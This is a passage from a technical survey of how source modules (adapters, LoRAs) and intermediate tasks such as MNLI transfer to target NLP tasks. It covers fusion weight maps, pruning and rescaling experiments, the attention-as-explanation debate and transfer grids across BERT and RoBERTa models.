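A map can identify good sources for a target only if its weights depend on the target, and the Stack Exchange study raises doubt that they do. Rücklé and colleagues gave their mixture 18 adapters, none of them for the target. They trained the fusion layer on the source forums and then applied it to new tasks, including questions about academic life and insurance. The maps for those two tasks were nearly the same, and the adapter from a forum about the English language dominated layers 9 and 10 in both.

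Rücklé and colleagues infer that certain combinations of adapters are useful for many tasks. But relative to joint training, fusion did best on the academic questions and worst on the insurance ones, with almost the same weights for both. The similarity is also less surprising because a single fusion layer, trained on neither task, produced both maps.

The weights on adapters can vary with the input when the adapters hold very different information. In *Mixture-of-Partitions*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2021) split a large database of medical facts into 20 parts and trained one adapter on each. They plotted the last layer's weights for six biomedical questions and found a different pattern each time. For one question, the weights were higher on three adapters whose parts of the database were rich in facts about tumours. These are six chosen examples, and BERT was no longer frozen when they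 trained the mixture. But the result shows that averaging over a whole dataset can hide differences in a fusion layer's weights between questions.

### Maps from 2025 and 2026

Newer maps mostly record something other than fusion weights. In *LoRA on the Go*, Lee, Das and colleagues (2025) trained 260 LoRAs on different tasks for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured how strongly each LoRA responds to an input by taking the l2 norm (length) of the vector it adds at the last token in the last layer. This norm measures the size of the change a module makes, which a fusion weight does not.

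Lee and colleagues' map for Qwen-2.5-7B shows blocks of related tasks, in which LoRAs trained on one group of tasks respond strongly to datasets from the same group. The method does no training on the target, so the size of the target's dataset cannot affect the pattern, and similarity between tasks is enough to produce it. They rescaled each LoRA's responses to run from 0 to 1 across the datasets, so the map shows which datasets a given LoRA responds to most, but not which LoRA responds most to a given dataset, which is what someone looking for a source needs to know.

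A LoRA that responds strongly isn't always useful either. On eight reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult test questions, LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 27.3% without any LoRA. Choosing and weighting 20 LoRAs by the strength of their responses raised this to 38.3%. AdapterSoup, an older method that chose the 20 LoRAs whose training text most closely resembled the input and weighted them equally, reached 42.5%.

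*LoRAWeaver* (2026) includes maps of the cosine similarity between LoRAs' outputs in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, with a separate map for each layer shown. Cosine similarity is 1 for two outputs that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Two tasks can look alike in one layer and unrelated in another, so the LoRAWeaver method chooses LoRAs separately for each layer. A single average over all layers, like the one Kumar and colleagues plotted, would hide these differences.

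## Tests that remove or rescale source modules

Activation maps don't show what a model would lose without a given module. Researchers have tested this mostly by removing modules from a trained mixture or changing their strength. They have sometimes retrained without a module instead, which can give a different result.

### Deleting the least activated adapters

Rücklé, Geigle and colleagues (2020), in *AdapterDrop*, sped up fusion by removing adapters. They trained fusion layers on RoBERTa-base over the adapters of eight GLUE tasks. With all eight fused, the model ran at only 38% of the speed of a fully fine-tuned model. For each fusion layer, they averaged every adapter's activation over the target's training set and removed the adapters with the lowest averages. With two adapters per layer, the model scored about as well as with all eight and ran 68% faster. The two adapters kept can differ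 from layer to layer, so the whole model may still use more than two.

The result supports reading the maps to mean that the model can do without low-weight modules. The result could have been different, because a module's weight is only part of its contribution.

The pruning experiment doesn't show that a high fusion weight means transfer. It deleted adapters from the bottom of the ranking, so it never tested the top ones, and the remaining adapters may include the target's own. On MRPC, the target's own adapter scored 88.4 alone, the same as fusion, so a mixture that kept little else would have lost nothing. RTE is more informative because fusion raised its score from 75.9 to 85.4. To keep a gain like that, a pruned mixture needs either another task's adapter or help from the fusion layer's own parameters. A more direct test would delete the most activated source adapter and compare the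 drop in score with the drop from deleting a random one.

Deleting a module also changes the weights of the modules that remain. In the earlier worked example, the weights were 0.24 for the own module, 0.67 for MNLI and 0.09 for QQP. Without the QQP module, the softmax gives 0.27 to the own module and 0.73 to MNLI. The new score therefore reflects both the missing module and the changed weights of the others.

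In a separate experiment, Rücklé and colleagues dropped adapters at random while they trained the fusion layer. With a 75% chance of dropping each adapter, the RTE score fell from 85.4 to 80.9, while the MRPC score rose slightly, from 88.4 to 89.3. Each layer had an average of two adapters at each training step, the same number that remained after pruning. The RTE score probably fell because those two were rarely the ones the task needed, but it was still five points higher than with RTE's own adapter alone.

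### Removing fusion from the lower layers

Rücklé and colleagues also removed adapters and fusion together from the lowest layers. To prepare the model for this, they drew a random number from 0 to 11 for each training batch and left the adapters and fusion out of that many layers, counting from the bottom. On RTE, they could then remove them from the first five layers before fusion fell behind the single adapter, which made the model 26% faster. On CoLA, fusion fell behind as soon as they removed them from the first layer. The researchers connect this with earlier findings that some linguistic tasks rely heavily on a model's first layers.

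Models that were not trained with missing layers lost accuracy fastest on all four datasets tested. So a model can do RTE without fusion in the lower layers if it is trained that way, but ordinarily trained fusion may still use those layers.

### Replacing attention with a few learned scales

Frohmann and colleagues went further and replaced the attention itself. Their method, ScaLearn, computes

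o = ω_1 ⊙ z_1 + … + ω_N ⊙ z_N

where z_n is the output of adapter n, ω_n is a list of 768 learned numbers, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The scales are the same for every token, and nothing forces them to add up to one. In smaller versions, a single number replaces each list, or all 12 layers share the same scales, or both. The table gives results for RoBERTa-base with eight source adapters. The parameter counts leave out the output layer, which every method trains.

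| Method | New parameters per target | GLUE mean | SuperGLUE mean | RTE (GLUE pool) | CB (SuperGLUE pool) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own adapter alone | none | 83.83 | 73.19 | 72.89 | 84.82 |
| Fusion layer | 21 million | 85.01 | 73.60 | 79.49 | 82.32 |
| List per module and layer | 74,000 | 85.36 | 75.55 | 82.06 | 90.89 |
| List per module | 6,000 | 85.35 | 75.74 | 80.87 | 93.04 |
| Number per module and layer | 96 | 85.02 | 74.20 | 80.07 | 89.11 |
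| Number per module | 8 | 85.14 | 74.93 | 80.04 | 91.61 |

On GLUE, the mixing methods are effectively tied, since their means differ by less than the typical spread between runs (about 0.5). This tie helps show where the gains come from. A fusion layer's gains may come partly from its own parameters, but a method that learns only eight numbers raised the RTE score by seven points. Eight numbers are too few to learn RTE, so almost all of that gain must come from the other adapters.

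If eight fixed numbers do equally well, the target tasks don't need most of the variation in fusion weights between layers that researchers have interpreted in activation maps. The choice of numbers still matters. Frohmann and colleagues also tried a version of AdapterSoup that averages the parameters of five adapters according to how similar their tasks' texts are. It scored 71.52 on GLUE, far below the target task's own adapter alone, although it too trained a new output layer.

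A scale is not directly comparable to a fusion weight. Each adapter's output is x + a_n, its input plus its change, so with one number per module the formula becomes

o = (ω_1 + … + ω_N)x + ω_1a_1 + … + ω_Na_N

The weights in a fusion layer add up to one, but the scales in ScaLearn can have any sum, so they also set the strength of the input x. Frohmann and colleagues start each scale near 2/N, which is 0.25 for eight modules, so x starts at about double strength. When they used a softmax to make the scales add up to one, the mean GLUE score fell from 85.36 to 84.77. Most of the loss was on two small datasets, RTE (82.06 to 79.28) and MRPC (87.75 to 85.83), while scores on QQP and QNLI rose slightly.

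Before building their method, Frohmann and colleagues multiplied a single adapter's output by a fraction between 0 and 1 in every layer, trained a new output layer for each fraction, and measured the target score. Larger fractions usually gave better scores, but for some pairs of tasks a weakened adapter beat the same adapter at full strength. These results do not isolate the adapter's effect, because the output includes the adapter's input, so the fraction shrinks that input along with the change the adapter makes to it.

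The maps of the learned scales differ from Pfeiffer and colleagues' maps, in which the MNLI and QQP adapters stood out for small targets. The target's own adapter usually had the largest scale. Most source adapters had scales close to zero, but a few had high ones, particularly in the upper layers, and some scales exceeded 1. With one number per module, the target's own adapter again usually had the largest scale, though less clearly on SuperGLUE. The two sets of maps come from different pretrained models and partly different tasks, so they don't contradict each other. But they show that a small target can gain from other tasks while its own adapter keeps the largest weight.

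### Changing the pool

RTE belongs to both GLUE and SuperGLUE, so Frohmann and colleagues report results for it as a target with two different pools of sources. Only the GLUE pool contains MNLI and QQP.

| Method | RTE gain over own adapter, GLUE pool | RTE gain, SuperGLUE pool |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion layer | +6.60 | +3.14 |
| List per module and layer | +9.17 | +5.99 |
| Number per module | +7.15 | +1.95 |

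Every method gained more from the GLUE pool, as we would expect if MNLI is a good source for RTE. The pools differ in their other tasks too, so MNLI may not explain the whole difference. The gains without MNLI suggest that tasks less similar to RTE can also help.

In the SuperGLUE pool, the only NLI dataset besides CB is RTE, which is also small. ScaLearn with a list of scales per module and layer still raised CB from 84.82 to 90.89. Pooling all 15 GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks, which added MNLI, raised the score to 96.07, or about three more correct answers out of 56.

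The fusion layer lowered CB's score with both pools, to 82.32 and 83.57, whereas Pfeiffer and colleagues found a gain of 3.58 points with the same pretrained model. Frohmann and colleagues had only 225 training examples, plus 25 for deciding when to stop training, and 21 million parameters may be too many to train on so little data. If so, a poor fusion score is weak evidence about whether the sources are useful.

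Frohmann and colleagues also tested targets with only 4, 16, 32 or 100 training examples. They trained the target's own adapter and the mixing parameters on these few examples, but the source adapters on their full datasets. ScaLearn beat the single adapter and the fusion layer at every size on GLUE and SuperGLUE. On HumSet, a set of classification tasks for humanitarian crisis reports, it beat both at every size except 4. However, they used up to 5,000 labelled validation examples to decide when to stop training, which someone with only 100 labelled examples would not have.

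### When deletion exaggerates a module's importance

Deleting a module can have a very different effect from training without it, as a study of language adapters shows. A language adapter is a module trained on unlabelled text in one language. Researchers stack it with a task adapter instead of giving it a weight. In principle, one can train the task adapter in English with the English language adapter in place, then swap in the Swahili one to do the same task in Swahili. Kunz and Holmström (2024), in *The Impact of Language Adapters in Cross-Lingual Transfer for NLU*, compared this swap with three alternatives on two multilingual models, XLM-R and mBERT. The table gives the average accuracy over three tasks (NLI, paraphrase detection and commonsense reasoning) and many language pairs.

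| Language adapter at test time | XLM-R | mBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Target language's adapter | 72.6 | 62.7 |
| Source language's adapter, kept from training | 70.2 | 64.8 |
| None, removed after training | 71.0 | 59.8 |
| None, in training or testing | 72.6 | 64.9 |

On mBERT, a model trained without a language adapter did as well as one that kept its language adapter. Removing the adapter after training lowered the score by five points, which would make it look important if deletion were the only test. The score probably fell because the task adapter had adjusted to the language adapter's output during training, not because the task needed the information in the language adapter.

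Swapping in the target language's adapter sometimes greatly reduced accuracy. When mBERT was trained on English NLI and tested on Arabic, it scored 62.7% with the English adapter and 38.7% with the Arabic one, not far above the 33.3% expected from guessing. Target-language adapters consistently helped XLM-R on the commonsense task, but the gain was small. They averaged 53.8%, compared with 50.3% for a model without language adapters and 50% for guessing. Kunz and Holmström conclude that language adapters play no "interpretable role" in these tasks, though they recommend trying them case by case because the gains are occasionally large.

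The same caution applies to fusion. Deleting the MNLI adapter may lower the score of a fusion layer trained with it in the pool, even if a layer trained without that adapter would have scored as well as the original.

### A module's value alone and in company

Researchers can measure a module by itself or by what a mixture loses without it. The second measure is the leave-one-out value. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FCPRAG*, used it for LoRAs that each hold the contents of one text passage. For every question, their system retrieves three passages, merges the three LoRAs, and answers with the merged model. The leave-one-out value of LoRA i is

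δ_i = F1(all three) − F1(all except i)

where F1 measures how well the words of the answer match the reference answer. All the LoRAs have equal weight in this calculation.

On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, Zhu and colleagues ranked each question's three LoRAs by leave-one-out value and by how well each did alone. The average rank correlation was near zero (0.0127), but the same LoRA came first in both rankings for 67% of the questions, twice the rate expected by chance.

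For the questions that link two passages through a shared fact, the top LoRA matched 76% of the time, but the correlation was 0.0098. These figures are hard to reconcile unless two or more LoRAs had the same value on many questions, for example because removing either changed nothing. With three LoRAs and no ties, the correlation for a single question is at least 0.5 when the top LoRA matches and at least −1 when it doesn't, so the average would be at least 0.76 × 0.5 − 0.24 × 1 = 0.14. If there were many ties, both figures depend on how the researchers treated them, and neither is a clean measure of agreement.

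Zhu and colleagues provide better evidence by using leave-one-out values to train a small network, the fusion controller, that chooses merge weights. It reached an F1 of 33.91 when trained on these values and 32.47 when trained on how each LoRA performed by itself. Almost all of the gain was on questions that compare two things. This suggests that a source module's performance by itself can be a poor guide to its value in a mixture, at least for LoRAs that hold facts.

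Leave-one-out values can also mislead when modules are redundant. Suppose a pool contains an MNLI module and an SNLI module that help RTE in the same way. Removing either one doesn't lower the score, because the other still provides the same help, so both have a value of zero. Removing both could lower the score by several points. A value of zero therefore means that a module is replaceable within its pool, and its task may still be a useful source.

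### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) had already studied a similar question about attention over words, testing whether the words with the highest weights were responsible for a model's output. Most of their models used a BiLSTM, which reads a text in both directions, followed by an attention layer that weights the words.

Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, which were how sensitive the output is to small changes in the word and how much the output changes when the word is removed. The average rank correlation between attention and the first measure ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets. They then looked for alternative weights that would give the same prediction. In one negative film review, the model put high weight on "waste", but very different weights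 that emphasized "was" left the output at 0.01.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but not their argument from alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen those weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide an explanation without providing the only one. They proposed several checks, starting with whether the model needs attention at all. On a news classification task, fixing all the weights to be equal lowered F1 only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the learned weights could explain little of the model's performance there. On predicting diabetes from hospital records, the same change lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706.

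In another check, they gave the attention weights to a simpler model that sees each word without its context. On the diabetes task, this model scored an F1 of 0.753 with the original model's weights, 0.503 with weights from a model they had trained to attend differently while making similar predictions, and 0.404 with equal weights. The original weights therefore carried information about which words mattered.

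Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, limited their human study to tasks where attention agrees well with other measures of importance. They still found that using attention as an explanation did not increase people's trust in a model or reliance on it.

Jain and Wallace's findings partly carry over to fusion layers. They found much better agreement (0.48 to 0.84) in simple models that process each word separately than in BiLSTMs, and suggested that BiLSTMs do worse because each word's representation already mixes in the others. Fusion has a similar problem from the second layer up. The token representation entering layer 9 already contains the changes made by every module in layers 1 to 8. A high weight on the MNLI module in layer 9 therefore describes its response to a mixture, and removing the module from every layer also changes the inputs to all the others.

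Wiegreffe and Pinter's check with equal weights is also useful for modules. In Zhu and colleagues' system, merging the passage LoRAs with equal weights gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 an average F1 of 37.12 on a second set of multi-step questions. An untrained controller with random parameters scored the same, while the trained controller scored 41.41. The learned weights matter in this system, so it makes sense to ask what they reflect.

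Another of their checks is to compare the weights from several random seeds. This takes fairly little compute for fusion because only the mixing parameters need retraining. If a source's high weight disappears with another seed while the score stays the same, the target does not need that particular source. Frohmann and colleagues' maps of learned scales come from a single seed.

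## Training on an intermediate task first, and the case of natural language inference

Deleting a module from a finished mixture can make the module look more important than it is. Sequential training allows a more direct test. Researchers train one copy of a model on a source task and then on the target, train another copy on the target alone, and compare the two. Both copies are trained on the same target data, so any difference comes from the source task or from chance.

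### Three large sources for BERT

In their 2018 experiments, Phang and colleagues compared three labelled sources, MNLI, SNLI and QQP, each with more than 360,000 examples. They included QQP because it resembles MNLI in size and two-sentence format but involves a different task. They included SNLI to separate the effect of the NLI task from that of MNLI's varied text. Each stage of training adjusted all the weights. The table gives development-set scores for the larger BERT on six GLUE targets.

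| Target | What the model decides | No source | MNLI first | SNLI first | QQP first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | entailment or not | 70.0 | 83.4 | 80.1 | 74.7 |
| QNLI | whether a sentence answers a question | 89.4 | 90.5 | 89.8 | 89.5 |
| STS-B | how similar two sentences are | 90.3 | 91.0 | 90.7 | 90.9 |
| MRPC | whether two sentences are paraphrases | 89.0 | 89.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| SST-2 | whether a film review is positive | 92.5 | 93.2 | 92.7 | 93.1 |
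| CoLA | whether a sentence is acceptable English | 62.1 | 59.8 | 57.0 | 56.8 |

Scores on MNLI and QQP, the two largest targets, changed by at most 0.1 point whichever source came first. RTE gained 13.4 points from training on MNLI first, which is about equal to the total net gain across all nine GLUE tasks. Picking the best of 20 runs may have inflated the RTE gain, since on GLUE's hidden test set RTE rose by only ten points, from 70.1 to 80.1.

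The drop in CoLA score is less consistent. On the smaller BERT, intermediate training on MNLI raised the score from 55.2 to 59.0, although SNLI and QQP still lowered it. QQP also lowered the smaller BERT's score on MRPC, the other paraphrase task, from 86.8 to 84.3, while MNLI raised it to 88.5. The QQP adapter had high weight for MRPC in the activation maps, so a source with high weight in a mixture can still be a poor starting point for training.

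Phang and colleagues also tested whether the two tasks need separate training stages, using OpenAI's first GPT model. It scored 54.2 on RTE after training on RTE alone and 70.4 after training on MNLI first, then RTE. Training on both tasks at once gave 68.6, and following this with more training on RTE gave 67.5. Separate stages did at least as well as joint training, but this is only one pair of tasks.

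### Eleven sources for RoBERTa-large

Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues (*Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding*, 2020) tested what makes a good source by pairing 11 sources with each of ten targets. Eight of the targets come from SuperGLUE, and the other two test commonsense reasoning. They used RoBERTa-large, a stronger model than BERT, adjusted all its weights in both stages, and ran every combination three times.

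| Source | What the model does | Training examples | Average change over ten targets | Change on RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos QA | answers questions about causes and effects in blog posts | 25,588 | +2.6 | +5.1 |
| HellaSwag | picks the most plausible continuation | 39,905 | +2.0 | +4.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | answers general-knowledge questions | 9,741 | +1.9 | +3.4 |
| MNLI | NLI | 392,702 | +0.7 | +3.1 |
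| SciTail | NLI on science texts | 23,596 | +0.2 | +3.4 |
| SST-2 | judges sentiment | 67,349 | −0.4 | +2.6 |
| QA-SRL | answers questions about verbs | 44,837 | −1.3 | +1.1 |
| QAMR | answers questions about words in a sentence | 73,561 | −1.8 | +0.6 |
| QQP | detects paraphrases | 363,846 | −7.1 | −2.4 |
| SocialIQA | answers questions about social situations | 33,410 | −7.9 | −4.3 |
| CCG | gives each word a grammatical category | 38,015 | −9.9 | −18.2 |

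Pruksachatkun and colleagues conclude that sources requiring inference and complex reasoning tend to work best. MNLI is one of these, but it ranks fourth on average. Even on RTE, an NLI target, three commonsense sources and SciTail beat it. One reason for the small gains is that RoBERTa-large scored 83.5 on RTE without a source, about what BERT reached only after training on MNLI. A gain of 3.1 points on RTE's 278 development examples is eight or nine more correct answers.

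The averages at the bottom of the table make a typical pairing look worse than it is. RoBERTa-large already scored 99.1 on CB, so its score could fall much further than it could rise. QQP lowered it by 31 points, which accounts for 3.1 of QQP's average loss of 7.1. QQP slightly improved results on COPA (by 0.7), where the task is to choose the more likely cause or effect of an event, and on WiC (by 1.4), where the task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, although the paper's text describes QQP as hurting every target.

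Some of the large losses come from degenerate runs, which fail to learn and score about the same as always guessing the most common answer. The evidence comes from 25 further tests, called probing tasks, on which Pruksachatkun and colleagues fine-tuned the same models. Training on QQP first lowered the average part-of-speech tagging score over three runs from 98.1 to 0.7, so all three must have failed. On a test of which words a sentence contains, the score was 99.8 without a source task. Training first on QQP lowered it by 33.8 points and on SocialIQA by 33.3, about the drop that one failed run in three would produce.

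Runs without a source can fail too, which creates false gains. In a test of the roles that phrases play in a sentence, the score was 61.9 without a source and 93.2 with MNLI. The first score is almost exactly two thirds of the second, so one of the three baseline runs had probably failed.

Pruksachatkun and colleagues suggest that forgetting also contributes. Target scores correlated with scores on three probing tasks that involve detecting scrambled sentences, for instance ones with two words swapped. These are the probing tasks most similar to the hidden-word task used in pretraining. QQP, SocialIQA and CCG tended to lower the scores on them, while the good sources did little harm. For two of the three, the correlation came almost entirely from differences in how much a source hurt. So forgetting may explain why some sources do damage, but not why others help.

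### Forty-two sources with adapters

In the largest of these experiments, *What to Pre-Train on?*, Poth, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2021) trained an adapter on each of 42 source tasks, then continued training it on each of 11 target tasks, keeping the pretrained model frozen. They limited every target to 1,000 training examples because small targets benefit most from an intermediate task. On RoBERTa-base, with results averaged over five runs, the intermediate task improved results for 243 of the 462 pairs (53%) and worsened them for 203 (44%). Only five of the 11 targets improved on average across all the sources.

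| Target | Type of task | No source | MNLI first | SNLI first | Best source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | classification | 65.56 | 83.47 | 76.39 | 84.40 (ANLI) |
| BoolQ | classification | 62.17 | 75.86 | 69.61 | 76.75 (ANLI) |
| STS-B | classification | 87.35 | 89.25 | 85.90 | 89.93 (SciTail) |
| Rotten Tomatoes (sentiment) | classification | 88.35 | 88.31 | 82.78 | 92.03 (SST-2) |
| COPA | multiple choice | 56.68 | 76.20 | 72.36 | 79.92 (SocialIQA) |
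| CommonsenseQA | multiple choice | 49.12 | 48.80 | 42.21 | 56.41 (SocialIQA) |
| QuAIL (reading) | multiple choice | 61.94 | 61.27 | 52.53 | 67.89 (RACE) |
| ComplexQuestions | finding an answer in a text | 28.24 | 31.52 | 19.08 | 44.40 (SQuAD 2.0) |
| DROP | finding an answer in a text | 43.42 | 43.95 | 14.66 | 59.78 (SQuAD 2.0) |
| Named-entity tagging | labelling each word | 85.74 | 85.59 | 32.29 | 87.96 (WNUT17) |
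| Dependency labelling | labelling each word | 79.96 | 71.41 | 28.62 | 82.25 (POS-EWT) |

ANLI is a set of NLI examples that people wrote to fool existing models, and RACE contains reading comprehension questions from English exams. Named-entity tagging means marking the names of people, places and organisations. Dependency labelling means naming each word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on.

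In all 11 rows, the best source has the same type as the target. Poth and colleagues found that transfer was stronger within a type than across types for every target, and that sources of other types lowered the score on average for eight of the 11. They define types by the kind of output the model produces, but tasks of one type often share other things. For example, most of the datasets that involve finding an answer in a text use passages from Wikipedia or the web, so similar text may explain part of the advantage.

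The type rule also has exceptions. RACE is a multiple-choice source, but it raised the RTE score to 83.32 and the BoolQ score to 76.72, about as high as the best NLI sources did.

BoolQ's gains are measured against a weak baseline. The score without a source was 62.17, and it was the same to two decimals after 15 different sources, including SQuAD and part-of-speech tagging. We would expect this if the model gave every question the same answer. MNLI's 13.7-point gain on BoolQ is therefore over an adapter that had learned nothing from 1,000 examples. COPA's baseline was also weak, since 56.68 is not far above guessing between two options. On BERT, the baseline was higher, at 67.04, and MNLI raised the score only to 69.00.

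The results for RTE are more secure, because training on MNLI first raised BERT's score (from 60.94 to 78.10) about as much as RoBERTa's. Sources that did well with one model generally did well with the other. The rank correlation between the two models was 0.94 for averages over all targets and 0.68 for single targets.

Training on SNLI first caused the most striking losses, lowering named-entity tagging by 53 points and dependency labelling by 51, even though it raised RTE by 11. Poth and colleagues suggest that such losses may come from catastrophic forgetting. Because the pretrained weights were frozen and could not be overwritten, the damage must be in the adapter, which starts training on the target in a state that 1,000 examples are too few to undo. A researcher could therefore avoid the loss by starting with a fresh adapter, whereas full fine-tuning would require going back to an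 earlier copy of the model.

### English sources, tests in other languages

A source in one language can also help a target in another. Phang, Calixto and colleagues (2020), in *English Intermediate-Task Training Improves Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer Too*, trained XLM-R Large, which covers 100 languages, on one of nine English sources. They then trained it on the target's English data, if there was any, and tested it in other languages. The targets were nine tasks from XTREME, a collection that spans 40 languages.

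Two versions of SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, have higher averages than MNLI, which the paper's text names as the best source. SQuAD 2.0 raised the average score by 8.2 points from a baseline of 67.2, SQuAD 1.1 by 8.1 and MNLI by 7.5. HellaSwag followed with 7.0, while QQP lowered the average by 1.5.

MNLI's entire gain came from two tasks that require finding sentences with the same meaning in different languages. It added 20.0 points on BUCC and 48.8 on Tatoeba, while its effects on the other seven tasks roughly cancelled out. The two retrieval tasks have no training data, so without a source task the model had only its pretraining. The Tatoeba baseline was also low, at 31.0. The XTREME paper had reported 57.3 for the same model, which would cut MNLI's gain to about 22 points. SQuAD's advantage over MNLI came mostly from question answering, including a gain of about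 ten points on TyDiQA, which has only 3,696 training examples. This fits the pattern of better transfer between tasks of the same type.

Translating the source data did not consistently help across tasks. Training on MNLI in Swahili raised Swahili Tatoeba by 47.9 points, against 24.9 for MNLI in English, but for German the gains from translated and English MNLI were nearly equal (33.7 and 32.7).

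### Why the grids disagree about QQP and SocialIQA

The grids from Pruksachatkun and colleagues and from Poth and colleagues share four targets and several sources. In each cell below, the first number is the change for RoBERTa-large with full training, and the second is for RoBERTa-base with adapters and 1,000 target examples.

| Source | RTE | BoolQ | COPA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
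| MNLI | +3.1 / +17.9 | +1.4 / +13.7 | −0.7 / +19.5 | −2.6 / −0.3 |
| Cosmos QA | +5.1 / +13.7 | +1.1 / +12.1 | +6.0 / +21.8 | +0.1 / +4.7 |
| HellaSwag | +4.8 / +11.3 | +0.7 / +7.3 | +6.7 / +20.6 | +0.4 / +6.9 |
| SocialIQA | −4.3 / +12.8 | −2.8 / +11.2 | −3.7 / +23.2 | −7.8 / +7.3 |
| QQP | −2.4 / +7.2 | −4.2 / +0.9 | +0.7 / +15.5 | −7.6 / −0.3 |
| *Score without a source* | 83.5 / 65.6 | 86.6 / 62.2 | 86.0 / 56.7 | 74.0 / 49.1 |

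The two experiments mostly agree on how QQP compares with the other sources. With adapters, QQP gave the smallest gain of the five sources on RTE, BoolQ and COPA, and tied with MNLI for the smallest on CommonsenseQA. Its gains on these tasks reflect the low baselines, which almost any source could improve.

SocialIQA's ranking reverses between the two grids: it is the worst of the five sources on three of the four targets in one, and the best on two of them in the other. Averaged over all 11 of Poth and colleagues' targets, it gained 5.5 points, more than MNLI's 4.3. Pruksachatkun and colleagues found their result surprising, since similar commonsense sources did well. The most likely explanation is failed training. They trained each source model three times, and a single bad SocialIQA model would have lowered the average on every target. A failed run does less harm with adapters because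 the pretrained weights stay intact. But the grids also differ in model size and amount of target data, and no experiment changes these factors one at a time.

The baseline matters even when the signs agree. Sachdeva, Uppal and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models*, propose a measure that allows for it, the Perfection Gap Factor:

PGF = (score with the source − score without it) / (ceiling − score without it)

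A rise from 90 to 93 closes 60% of the gap to a ceiling of 95, while a rise from 40 to 50 closes only 18%. With a ceiling of 100, training on MNLI first closed 45% of the gap on RTE for the larger BERT, 52% for RoBERTa-base with adapters and 19% for RoBERTa-large. So the smaller gain on RoBERTa-large isn't only due to less room to improve. Stronger pretrained models may already have more of what can be learned from MNLI.

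Tasks that label each word are consistently poor sources for other kinds of target. CCG had the lowest average in Pruksachatkun and colleagues' grid, and in the cross-lingual experiment it lowered scores on all seven non-retrieval targets. With adapters, a part-of-speech source lowered the score on RTE from 65.56 to 53.14 and on CommonsenseQA from 49.12 to 23.11.

### Why natural language inference might transfer

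The simplest explanation is the shared format, since MNLI, RTE, MRPC and STS-B all require a model to judge how two texts are related. Phang and colleagues found in 2018 that two-sentence targets gained more than single-sentence ones. But QQP has the same format and gave RTE only part of the benefit that MNLI did: 4.7 points versus 13.4 on BERT, and 7.2 versus 17.9 with adapters.

Even some of this smaller gain may have little to do with sentence pairs. In the adapter grid, two single-sentence sources also raised RTE. TREC, which classifies questions by the type of answer they need, added 4.8 points, and SST-2 added 4.3. Perhaps any reasonable classification task gives the adapter a better start than random parameters. RACE, whose format differs from RTE's, raised RTE by 17.8 points, so a large gain doesn't require a matching format either.

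Training on the source task may also prepare the part of the model that produces the answer. A classifier built on BERT reads its answer from a special token that pretraining had already used for a classification task, whereas GPT reads it from the last token of the input, which its pretraining had never used for classification. Phang and colleagues suggest this as a reason why GPT gained more than BERT. On MRPC, MNLI raised GPT's score from 80.1 to 87.3 and QQP raised it to 83.1, while the larger BERT's score hardly changed. This could explain why many sources help a little, but not why MNLI helps more than QQP, because both train the same token.

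MNLI may help more than other sources because it covers a range of genres. The comparison with SNLI, which has only photo captions, partly supports this. MNLI beat the larger SNLI on all six targets in the BERT table above and all 11 in the adapter table. On RTE, it led by 3.3 points with BERT and 7.1 with adapters. But SNLI still beat QQP on RTE in both experiments, so on these numbers the range of genres accounts for a modest part of the benefit.

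SNLI may have damaged tagging for another reason. SICK is an NLI dataset whose sentences also describe images and videos, but it has only 4,400 examples. It left named-entity tagging at 85.45 and dependency labelling at 79.23, close to the scores without a source, and it raised RTE to 75.02, nearly as high as SNLI did. So small amounts of caption text were not harmful here.

Long training on a single task may be part of the problem. The four largest sources in the grid (Yelp reviews, SNLI, MNLI and QQP) all lowered dependency labelling by more than eight points. Dataset size can't be the whole explanation, because HotpotQA, with 90,000 examples, lowered it by 25 points. The pretrained model also matters, since SNLI lowered named-entity tagging by 16 points on BERT, far less than on RoBERTa.

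Another explanation is that the model learns from NLI to work out what a text implies, which many other tasks need. The sources that helped RTE most in the adapter grid were ANLI, MNLI and RACE, followed by Cosmos QA, SocialIQA and MultiRC. All six require drawing conclusions from a text, which fits this explanation well. However, a source can help even when the model does poorly on it. RoBERTa's ANLI adapter was the best source for RTE, although it answered only 41.5% of ANLI's test questions correctly, where guessing gives 33%.

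Pruksachatkun and colleagues tried to isolate the particular skills involved but could not. Target scores correlated more strongly with semantic probing tasks, such as deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, than with most tests of grammar. The researchers judged these correlations "too diffuse" to support more specific conclusions. Some correlation was to be expected, because their target tasks mostly test semantics and reasoning.

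If inference is what makes a source useful, then MNLI's prominence partly reflects which other sources are available and how well the model can learn them. The smaller BERT scored only 38% on HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25%, and training on HellaSwag first raised RTE scores by about 7 points in Poth and colleagues' BERT experiments. RoBERTa-base scored 62% on HellaSwag and gained 11 points on RTE. With RoBERTa-large, HellaSwag overtook MNLI as a source for RTE. The three experiments differ in other ways, but they suggest that harder reasoning tasks become better sources as pretrained models improve, while MNLI's advantage shrinks.

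More NLI data does not restore that advantage. In the cross-lingual experiments, Phang and colleagues combined ANLI, MNLI and SNLI into a source of 1.1 million examples. Training on this source first raised the XTREME average by 6.6 points, less than training on MNLI alone.

### Grids on newer models

In recent transfer grids, researchers usually train a LoRA on one task and test it directly on others, without a second stage of training. The scores therefore measure the side effects of training on the source, including any habits the model picks up, not whether the source would be a good starting point for training on the target.

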